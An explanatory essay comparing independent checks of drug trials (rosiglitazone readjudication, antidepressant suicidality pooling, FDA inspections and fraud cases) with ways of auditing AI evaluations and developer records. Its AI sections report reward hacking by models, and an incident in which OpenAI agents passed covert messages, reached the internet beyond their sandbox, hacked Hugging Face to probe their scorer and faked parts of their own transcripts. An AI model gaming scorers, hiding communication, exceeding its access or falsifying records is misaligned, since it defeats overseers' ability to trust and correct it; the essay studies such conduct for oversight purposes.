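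In 2007, before RECORD finished, Steve Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials) that linked rosiglitazone to more heart attacks. RECORD's results were more reassuring. In each group, 14.5% of patients died of cardiovascular causes or went to hospital with a cardiovascular problem. The hazard ratio was 0.99, so these events happened at almost the same rate on rosiglitazone as on the older drugs. A ratio above 1 would have meant a higher rate on rosiglitazone.

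RECORD already had blind adjudication. A contractor prepared files that left out which treatment the patient received, two physicians judged each file, and a committee settled disagreements. But the clinic doctors, who knew the treatment, first decided what to report.

In October 2009 the FDA asked one of its medical officers, Thomas Marciniak, to review the trial's cardiovascular events. Most patients' records ran to several hundred pages, so he reviewed the case report forms of 549 patients. He found 70 serious problems, about four in five of which favoured rosiglitazone. In eight cases, nobody had referred a possible event to the judges, and all eight patients were taking rosiglitazone. If such lapses were unrelated to the treatment, the chance of all eight patients being in that group would be about 0.4%. Marciniak also calculated that about 15 more heart attacks on rosiglitazone would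 have made the increase in risk statistically significant.

But his own review had weaknesses. Only 100 of the 549 patients were a random sample, and the rest were cases with disputed adjudications, so problems were probably less common in the trial as a whole. He also seems to have removed the treatment details from the files himself before judging them, which another FDA reviewer called unacceptable for work presented as blind, as reported in NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013). That weakens the 0.4% calculation, because someone who suspects a drug may search harder through the files of patients who took it. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, called the evidence of biased adjudication "exploratory" at the agency's advisory meeting in July 2010, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*.

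Twelve members of the 33-person panel voted to take rosiglitazone off the market, and 17 voted to keep it on sale with changes. On 23 September 2010 the FDA restricted it to patients who were already doing well on it and those for whom other drugs had failed and who did not want its competitor pioglitazone, according to FDA's *Updated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) to Restrict Access* (2011). Marciniak's findings helped to undermine the main evidence that rosiglitazone didn't cause heart attacks, though they didn't prove that it did. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency could not rely on RECORD, so the meta-analysis remained unanswered, according to MDedge's *FDA*.

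The restrictions almost ended the drug's use in the United States. The number of clinicians prescribing it fell from almost 109,000 to about 2,700, according to GSK figures reported in MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*.

### The second adjudication

The FDA also required GSK to have every death, heart attack and stroke in RECORD judged again. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group, did the work and GSK paid for it. Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. A computer program searched the trial database for signs of an event, and staff separately read the paper records to find what the program had missed. GSK removed the treatment details, and Duke's staff checked that it had done so. Two physicians then judged each case independently, and a committee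 of at least three settled disagreements. A committee also judged a random 5% of cases again without knowing the first verdict.

The search found 2,911 suspected events. After discarding duplicates and obvious false alarms, the physicians judged 2,210. They used RECORD's original definitions and, separately, new ones the FDA was developing. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports the hazard ratios below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

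| Outcome | Original adjudication | Duke, same definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The FDA's new definitions gave 0.97 for the combined outcome and 1.15 for heart attacks, so they made little difference either.

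Marciniak was right that the original process had missed events. Duke's physicians counted 11 heart attacks that the first panel had not, and rejected three that it had counted. Of the 11, five were in patients on rosiglitazone and six in patients on the older drugs. The number of patients with a heart attack rose by four in each group, far fewer than 15 more in one group.

The two panels disagreed about the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths they both judged, or 21%. Duke's physicians were more willing to call a cause unknown, for example when a patient with cancer had died long after the last visit. The trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular, so this raised the number of cardiovascular deaths from 131 to 184, an increase of 40%. The hazard ratio rose only from 0.84 to 0.90, because the extra deaths were spread over both groups.

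Duke could do little about missing records. It sent 197 queries to clinics and got new data from 42. Its physicians thought that 35% of the events they reviewed lacked enough information for a confident decision, though leaving those out didn't change the overall result. BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013) reports Marciniak's objection that GSK might not have given Duke complete data and that the FDA should have supplied them instead. No one could recover an event that a clinic doctor never wrote down. The heart attack result is also imprecise, because it is compatible with a risk anywhere from 20% lower to 59% higher on rosiglitazone. A large double-blind trial would have been the best way to settle the question, but the FDA had halted the one in progress.

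In June 2013 a new panel of 26 voted on the restrictions. Twelve wanted to ease them and seven to remove them entirely, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013), though no member felt able to rule out a risk completely. The FDA lifted the prescribing restrictions that November, saying its concern was "considerably reduced", in a statement quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). In 2015 it ended the rest of the drug's special safety programme (FDA, 2015).

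A trial can have real defects and still reach the right answer, so counting defects is a poor way to judge the answer. Marciniak's list justified a second adjudication, but only that adjudication could show how much the defects mattered. It also largely cleared GSK of distorting the scoring, and the company could hardly have cleared itself by checking its own work. The process took three years, during which few Americans could get the drug. If rosiglitazone was as safe as the alternatives, that delay was a drawback of independent review, though probably a modest one, because most patients could take something else.

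### Rescoring AI transcripts

RECORD's result still held after one of its counts rose 40%, because the trial compared two groups. The score on an AI capability test is usually a single success rate with no control group, so scoring errors don't cancel out.

Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a set of programming tasks and the scoring software passes 90. Someone reads the transcripts and finds that in 12 of the 90 the model cheated, perhaps by finding the answer file, and that 20 of the failures were refusals. The success rate could then be any of these:

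| | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as success | 45% | 50% |
| Cheating counts as failure | 39% | 43% |

All four calculations are correct. The 43% figure is probably the best one for a tester who wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, though it may be too low if the model would have solved a larger share of the refused tasks than of the others. A tester interested in safeguards would want to look at the refusals themselves. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown the skill being tested, but the cheating may be more worrying than the score.

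METR's work on OpenAI's model o3 shows how much reading transcripts can matter. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR looked for runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the timer when it was supposed to make a program faster. The model did this in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. Relabelling the cheating runs could change the HCAST success rate by less than one percentage point, so a tester who had read only HCAST transcripts might have concluded that the automatic scores were fine, even though nearly a third of the RE-Bench scores were suspect. METR thought the rates differed because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

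In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read the passing code and judged that none of it was ready to use as is, because of problems such as missing documentation and too few tests. The drop from 38% to zero partly reflects a stricter standard, and 18 tasks is a small sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But they show that changing the scorer can affect a result more than most changes of model do.

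In both cases METR read transcripts or code from its own tests. Its review of Anthropic's staff survey is probably the closest it has come to publicly rescoring a developer's own results. AI testing does not seem to have had a public equivalent of the Duke review, in which outsiders would rescore a developer's full set of results blind.

### Checking an automated grader

An AI grader can distort a result even when it is right most of the time. Imagine 1,000 answers about biology, of which 50 are truly dangerous. A grader that catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones will flag 45 + 38 = 83. The developer would report a rate of 8.3%, when the true rate is 5%. A reviewer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

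*true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

Here that is (0.083 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04), which gives 5%.

The catch rate is the hard part to measure. In this example, the grader passed 917 answers, five of which were dangerous. If experts reread a random 100 of the 917, they will more likely than not find none of the five, and may wrongly conclude that the grader misses nothing. They would do better to read more of the answers the grader found borderline, or to mix in answers they already know are dangerous. Using a second AI model as a check is cheap, but it may miss the same dangerous answers as the first.

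A blind rescoring of AI results could follow the same five steps as in medicine. Reviewers would need written definitions of success, cheating and refusal, and should not know which model produced a transcript or what the first grader decided. The sample should include failures as well as successes, because rechecking only successes can only lower the score. Even with the model's name hidden, experienced reviewers can sometimes recognize its style.

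For this, the tester needs the full transcripts and scoring code that a reanalysis would also use, plus:

- a list of every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, from which the tester and not the developer picks the sample
- the correct answers to the tasks
- the automated grader's instructions and its verdict on each run, held back from the readers until they have finished
- permission to put questions to the people who ran the test.

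Scoring outcomes again also takes time. If a transcript takes 20 minutes to read, having two people each read 300 transcripts takes 200 hours in total, not counting time to discuss disagreements. Five people could do that reading in a week. For tests involving dangerous biology or hacking, the readers would have to be specialists, and some would need security clearance.

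## Comparing products from different companies

Drug sponsors and AI developers don't normally see their competitors' raw data. An outside body that deals with several companies can pool their data, which may reveal a harm too rare for any one of them to notice. It can also give every company's product the same test, so the results are comparable.

### Antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in young people

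In 2003, results from trials of paroxetine, an antidepressant, raised the worry that antidepressants make some children and teenagers suicidal. Single trials couldn't settle this because, according to *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, they rarely include enough suicidal acts to test for an effect and usually exclude acutely suicidal people. Companies had also recorded suicidal events inconsistently, sometimes under vague labels such as "emotional lability".

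The FDA could ask all the companies for their data. Hammad and colleagues (2006), a team at the agency, combined 24 placebo-controlled trials with about 4,600 patients. Outside experts classified the possible suicidal events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. The team then calculated a risk ratio for each trial (the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo) and combined the ratios. This method compares patients only with others in the same trial, so it doesn't bias the result if one company recruited sicker patients than another.

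In depression trials of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class that includes paroxetine and Prozac, the pooled risk ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.68). Across all trials and drugs it was 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98). About 4% of patients on a drug and 2% of those on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

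Only one of the 24 trials gave a statistically significant result on its own. To see why, suppose that all 24 were identical, each with 96 patients on the drug and 96 on placebo, and that four patients on the drug and two on placebo had a suicidal event. The uncertainty depends mostly on the number of events:

*standard error of log(risk ratio) = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n)*

Here *a* and *b* are the events in the two groups and *n* is the number of patients in each.

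| | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 4 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 2.0 | 0.4–10.7 |
| All 24 trials | 96 of 2,304 | 48 of 2,304 | 2.0 | 1.4–2.8 |

The single trial's results are consistent with the drug cutting the risk by more than half, but also with it raising the risk tenfold. Even if the drug doubles the risk, about 27% of such trials would, by chance, have at least as many events on placebo as on the drug. A company with two or three trials could honestly have concluded that it had nothing to report.

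The pool had weaknesses too. Most of the events came from side-effect reports, and a patient who sees the doctor about nausea has an extra chance to mention suicidal thoughts. The questionnaires that doctors filled in at regular visits showed no increase on the drugs. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* reports that European regulators got a similar result from 22 short-term studies, with an odds ratio of 1.67 for young people with depression. But the two pools probably shared many trials, so the European result is weaker confirmation than it would be if the trials were separate.

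### The dispute over the warning

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers taking antidepressants. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007. People still disagree about whether the warning did more good than harm.

Gibbons and colleagues (2007) found that SSRI prescriptions for young Americans fell by about 22% after the warnings, and that youth suicide rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Most of 2004 had passed before the FDA ordered the boxed warning, so it is hard to blame that warning for the rise, though earlier public warnings might have contributed.

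Lu and colleagues (2014) used the records of 11 US health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% lower than expected from the earlier trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% higher. Suicides didn't change. Lu's team used the poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, but critics objected that many of them weren't attempts.

The argument continues. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* raised the possibility that the warning had done more harm than good. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, argue that the drugs do not increase completed suicide in younger people. Yet British regulators are still strengthening their safety information. In October 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency announced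 new and updated patient leaflets after what it called an "extensive" review (MHRA, 2026).

The fall in prescribing is fairly well established, but its effect on suicide is not. The FDA's result came entirely from suicidal thoughts and non-fatal acts, so it is also compatible with no increase in deaths. *Effects of somatic treatments* also covers another meta-analysis, which found one extra case of suicidal thoughts or attempts for every 143 young patients treated and one extra patient helped for every eight, or about 18 helped for each one harmed. The warning was probably worth having if it mainly made doctors watch new patients more closely, but it may not have been if it mainly stopped them prescribing, even though the finding behind it was sound.

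### The same hacking tests for OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI gives different developers' models the same tasks, whereas the FDA pooled companies' results into one estimate of a shared risk. AISI's main hacking suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The older GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

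Each model made an average of five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, the total for five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If that was the total, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. By a rough calculation, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, and the margin is wider for predicting how the models would do on other expert tasks. AISI's earlier report gave Mythos Preview a score of 73%, so that model's score changed between reports by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

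AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of users because of its hacking ability, while OpenAI had already put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT. The public therefore learned from the comparison that a widely available model was about as good at these tasks as one its developer considered too dangerous for general release. Nobody could have worked this out from the two system cards, because the companies used different tasks and settings in their own tests.

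People drew different conclusions from it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took it as a sign that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI recounts that some sceptics argued Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 had come out without causing a catastrophe. That argument is weak on its own, because attackers may need months to make use of a new model and OpenAI's safeguards may have held some of them back. However, OpenAI disclosed that AISI's experts got past those safeguards after six hours of work.

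The sceptics' argument also assumes that the two models were equal, but whether they were depends on the test. CAISI tested both for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), with the developers' outer layers of safeguards switched off. The table shows CAISI's scores, with standard errors, beside AISI's.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert capture-the-flag tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% |
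| AISI, The Last Ones, first results | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI, The Last Ones, with a newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CAISI, CTF-Archive-Diamond | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 57.2% ± 1.1 |

The two models also nearly tie on CTF-Archive-Diamond, another set of capture-the-flag tasks. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from it. Mythos Preview was 16.5 points ahead on this test, more than ten times the standard error of the difference. The test covers only 41 flaws in a single program, so the lead might be smaller elsewhere, but it's a good reason not to describe the two models as equally capable at hacking.

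### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. CAISI can download the weights, run the models on its own servers and publish the results without anyone's permission. The developers can't pick the tests or watch them. This testing matters more as the models spread, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use them, often in ways hard to track.

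The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best example of what CAISI can add. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the difference seems to come from the choice of tests rather than false numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on those questions and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 60%.

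CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, so it didn't pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. The suite could still be biased, because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and has some interest in finding American models ahead. Outsiders also can't check the private tests for themselves.

To put all the tests on one scale, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

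*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))*

It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts the abilities to points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 had 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 24% of the time. But the formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. Different tasks were hard for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and a single score would not show that difference.

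GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, on safeguards or on whether attackers could hijack the model, so CAISI's tests provided missing information instead of checking the company's claims. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack.

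The latest published evaluation appears to be of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it at 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

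CAISI has also stopped publishing some kinds of results. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and later that year CAISI measured censorship in an earlier Kimi model. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains nothing similar. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained about such omissions in a letter to the Commerce Department.

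Most of this testing comes too late to affect a release, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The results can still help a company decide whether to use a model, or help defenders understand what attackers now have.

### How a common test can mislead

Tests used to compare models go out of date quickly. All five models in CAISI's July comparison scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA-Diamond, which leaves little room to rank them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks on every attempt. By the time of the Kimi K3 report, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. AISI plans harder simulations with active defenders, but older models can't be compared with newer ones on a new test unless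 someone runs the older models on it.

Identical settings aren't always fair, because they may suit one model better than another. CAISI used Z.ai's own recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures long-term trends, although it knows that this understates what they can do and that recent models gain most from a higher limit. The ranking of two models could therefore depend on the limit. Results can also differ between reports on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. Testers could partly address these problems by publishing two scores for each model, one under standard settings and one under the best settings known for that model.

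A tester may also be unable to pass on what it learns. Suppose AISI finds a way past one company's safeguards and suspects the same method would work on a competitor's model. If its agreement with the first company makes the method confidential, AISI may not be allowed to warn the competitor. The public can't tell how often this happens. If the agreement permits, AISI might be able to try the method on the competitor's model and report only that result. The FDA could warn about antidepressants more easily, because it could put the same warning on every drug without showing any company a competitor's data. AISI also risks losing access, because a developer that dislikes how it looks in one comparison can decline to take part in the next.

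## Inspecting records and finding what was withheld

Reanalysis, rescoring and product comparisons all depend on what a company hands over. A statistician can't reanalyze a study that the company never submitted, and carefully invented data can pass every statistical check. Carlisle found false trials partly through traces such as copied rows, but a doctor who makes up a patient by slightly altering a real patient's readings leaves few traces. Someone has to go to the clinic and ask for the chart to learn whether the patient exists.

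### How the FDA inspects a trial site

An FDA inspection has roughly four stages:

1. Choose the site. Reviewers tend to pick clinics that enrolled many patients, reported unusually good results or drew a complaint.
2. Compare source records with the submitted data. Inspectors take hospital charts, laboratory reports and consent forms and check them against the sponsor's file. They want to know whether each patient existed and qualified for the trial, and whether side effects in the chart reached the sponsor. They also check how much of the drug the clinic received, gave out and returned.
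3. Interview staff about who examined the patients, who entered the data and who could change them.
4. Classify the findings. Inspectors give the clinic a written list of any objections. The FDA then classes the inspection as "no action indicated", "voluntary action indicated" or "official action indicated". After the last of these, it may exclude the site's data or bar the doctor from future trials.

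The second stage is effective because the clinic keeps the charts, so a sponsor that alters its own file can't easily change them to match.

But in *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. When inspectors proposed the most serious classification, senior officials downgraded it 68% of the time. The 1% figure is hard to update because the FDA publishes yearly counts of inspections but doesn't seem to publish the number of sites.

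The FDA inspects trials that support an approval more heavily than that. Demasi (2022), in the BMJ article *FDA oversight of clinical trials is "grossly inadequate," say experts*, reports that the agency inspected nine of 153 sites (6%) in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial, ten of 99 (10%) in Moderna's and five of 73 (7%) in a trial of the antiviral remdesivir for Covid-19. These rates may not be typical, since the pandemic made the trials unusually important but also made travel difficult.

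### Fraud in a telithromycin trial

Telithromycin is an antibiotic that Aventis sold as Ketek. In 2001 FDA advisers worried that it might damage the liver and wanted more safety data. Aventis ran study 3014, in which about 1,800 doctors gave more than 24,000 patients either telithromycin or an older antibiotic.

The FDA inspected the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, Anne Kirkman-Campbell of Gadsden, Alabama. Aventis paid $400 per patient, and she had enrolled more than 400. Inspectors found fabricated data, and she later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison. Ross (2007), who had reviewed the drug at the FDA, reports in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* that inspectors found serious violations at nine other busy sites and that the agency referred four of the ten sites for criminal investigation.

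Ten random visits would have had only a 0.6% chance of including Kirkman-Campbell's clinic, so a low inspection rate matters less when reviewers choose sites well. Because reviewers targeted their visits, the four referrals don't show that 40% of all sites were fraudulent.

In January 2003 the FDA presented study 3014 to its advisory committee without mentioning that inspectors had found reasons to distrust it. The committee voted 11 to 1 for approval. The agency later explained that it couldn't discuss an open criminal investigation, and that its approval in 2004 had relied on other evidence, including reports from countries where the drug was already sold. After cases of liver failure, some of them fatal, the FDA withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses in 2007.

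Journal readers are usually in the same position as those advisers. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had reported serious violations at one or more sites. In 22 of them (39%), the violations included false information. Only three (4%) of the 78 articles from the 57 trials mentioned the problems, and Seife found no corrections or retractions that mentioned them.

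Seife could include only trials that he could identify from heavily redacted documents. His finding also doesn't mean that 96% of the articles were wrong, because one bad clinic may make little difference to a trial with a hundred others. But readers couldn't judge the damage for themselves.

### Evidence that reached the FDA late

A site inspection doesn't help if the FDA doesn't know a study exists. Aprotinin, which Bayer sold as Trasylol, reduces bleeding during heart surgery. On 21 September 2006, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss published evidence that the drug could damage the kidneys and heart. A week earlier, Bayer had received preliminary results from a study it had commissioned, based on the hospital records of 67,000 patients. The results linked aprotinin to more deaths and more kidney damage. Bayer didn't mention the study at the meeting, and the advisers supported keeping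 the drug in use.

The FDA found out about the study within days because one of the researchers told the agency. Bayer called the omission a mistake and stressed that the results were preliminary. In 2007 a Canadian trial stopped early because more patients were dying on aprotinin, and Bayer suspended sales. The EMA later questioned that trial and in 2012 recommended allowing the drug again for some operations. So the withheld study may have exaggerated the danger, but the advisers should still have been able to consider it.

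Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register most clinical trials, which lets outsiders notice when results never appear. The requirement probably would not have exposed Bayer's study, which analyzed existing records and wasn't a trial.

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that can kill infants. By mid-March 2019 its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, knew of an allegation that someone had manipulated data from mouse tests used to compare the strength of two versions of the product. The FDA approved Zolgensma on 24 May. AveXis told the agency about the manipulation on 28 June, five weeks after the approval and too late to affect it.

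Novartis said it had wanted to complete its own investigation first. The FDA said it would probably have delayed approval if it had known, but it left Zolgensma on the market because the human trial results were unaffected. Novartis's silence probably left patients no worse off, and some may have been treated sooner. Still, Novartis decided when the FDA would learn about a problem in an application the agency was still reviewing.

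### The insider at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was an Indian company that made generic drugs. To get a generic approved, a company mainly has to show that the drug acts like the original and doesn't degrade in storage. FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plants without uncovering widespread falsification of the test results used to show this.

Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy manager, investigated the company's data and found invented results for many products. He resigned and contacted the FDA in 2005, at first under a false name. Ranbaxy later admitted, for example, that its staff had run some storage tests within days of one another instead of months apart. A reviewer who saw only a table with the correct intervals would have had no reason to object. Thakur could tell inspectors which numbers to doubt and where to find the real ones.

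The FDA still took until 2008 to block imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. An insider can be the only practical way to find a well-organized fraud, but the agency then has to gather evidence that doesn't depend on the insider's word.

### What an AI tester could inspect

FDA inspectors have a legal right to enter a trial site and copy its records. In the United States, AI testers see a developer's internal records only if the developer agrees. Those records can include evidence of incidents like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face.

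The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. The company's records held several earlier warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May, agents in training began leaving each other messages through Artifactory, a service for installing software packages. The agents also found a way onto the internet. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that complex forms of cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

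A tester reading those records in June might have seen the trend, but could easily have missed it among millions of ordinary steps. OpenAI found it with monitoring tools that it had adjusted after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

Interviews might have been more useful. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents overloaded Artifactory, but the response leads didn't know about the message board or its significance. They rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board. Someone who interviewed both teams and asked about the earlier activity could have connected it to the July incident.

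Testers can also inspect the results a developer discarded. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the attack. Dropping those 198 as broken would raise a model's score, just as leaving out crashed runs does. Dropping them could be sensible, since some tasks have no solution, but readers should know about it. The unsolved tasks also mattered for safety here, because they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

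Logs of internal use could show what a model does when employees give it real work rather than a test. Incident logs could also show how models behave, and developers are not the only organizations that have incidents. The Office of Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that AISI had disclosed unsanctioned actions by agents in its own cybersecurity tests.

The developer keeps both the original of each of these records and the version it shows to outsiders, a weakness that a hospital chart doesn't have. An inspector can sometimes get around this by using another organization's logs. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

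### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

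*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to trick the scoring software. They had already worked out the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. The main purpose of their attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

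The investigators saw far more raw material than METR had for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and eventually received about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied the rest, and they substantially revised their report. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

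They also ran a check similar to an FDA inspector's comparison of charts with submitted data. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this, they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

An AI inspector has to consider that the model under investigation may have altered the evidence, a problem with no real parallel in a clinic. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

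The investigation had other limits:

- OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The misbehaviour in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- The agreed questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of the company's own investigation.
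- The investigators couldn't run the main model to see whether it would do the same again.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- They had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't exclude that it had misled them.
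- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI gave reasons for some of these limits. It said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

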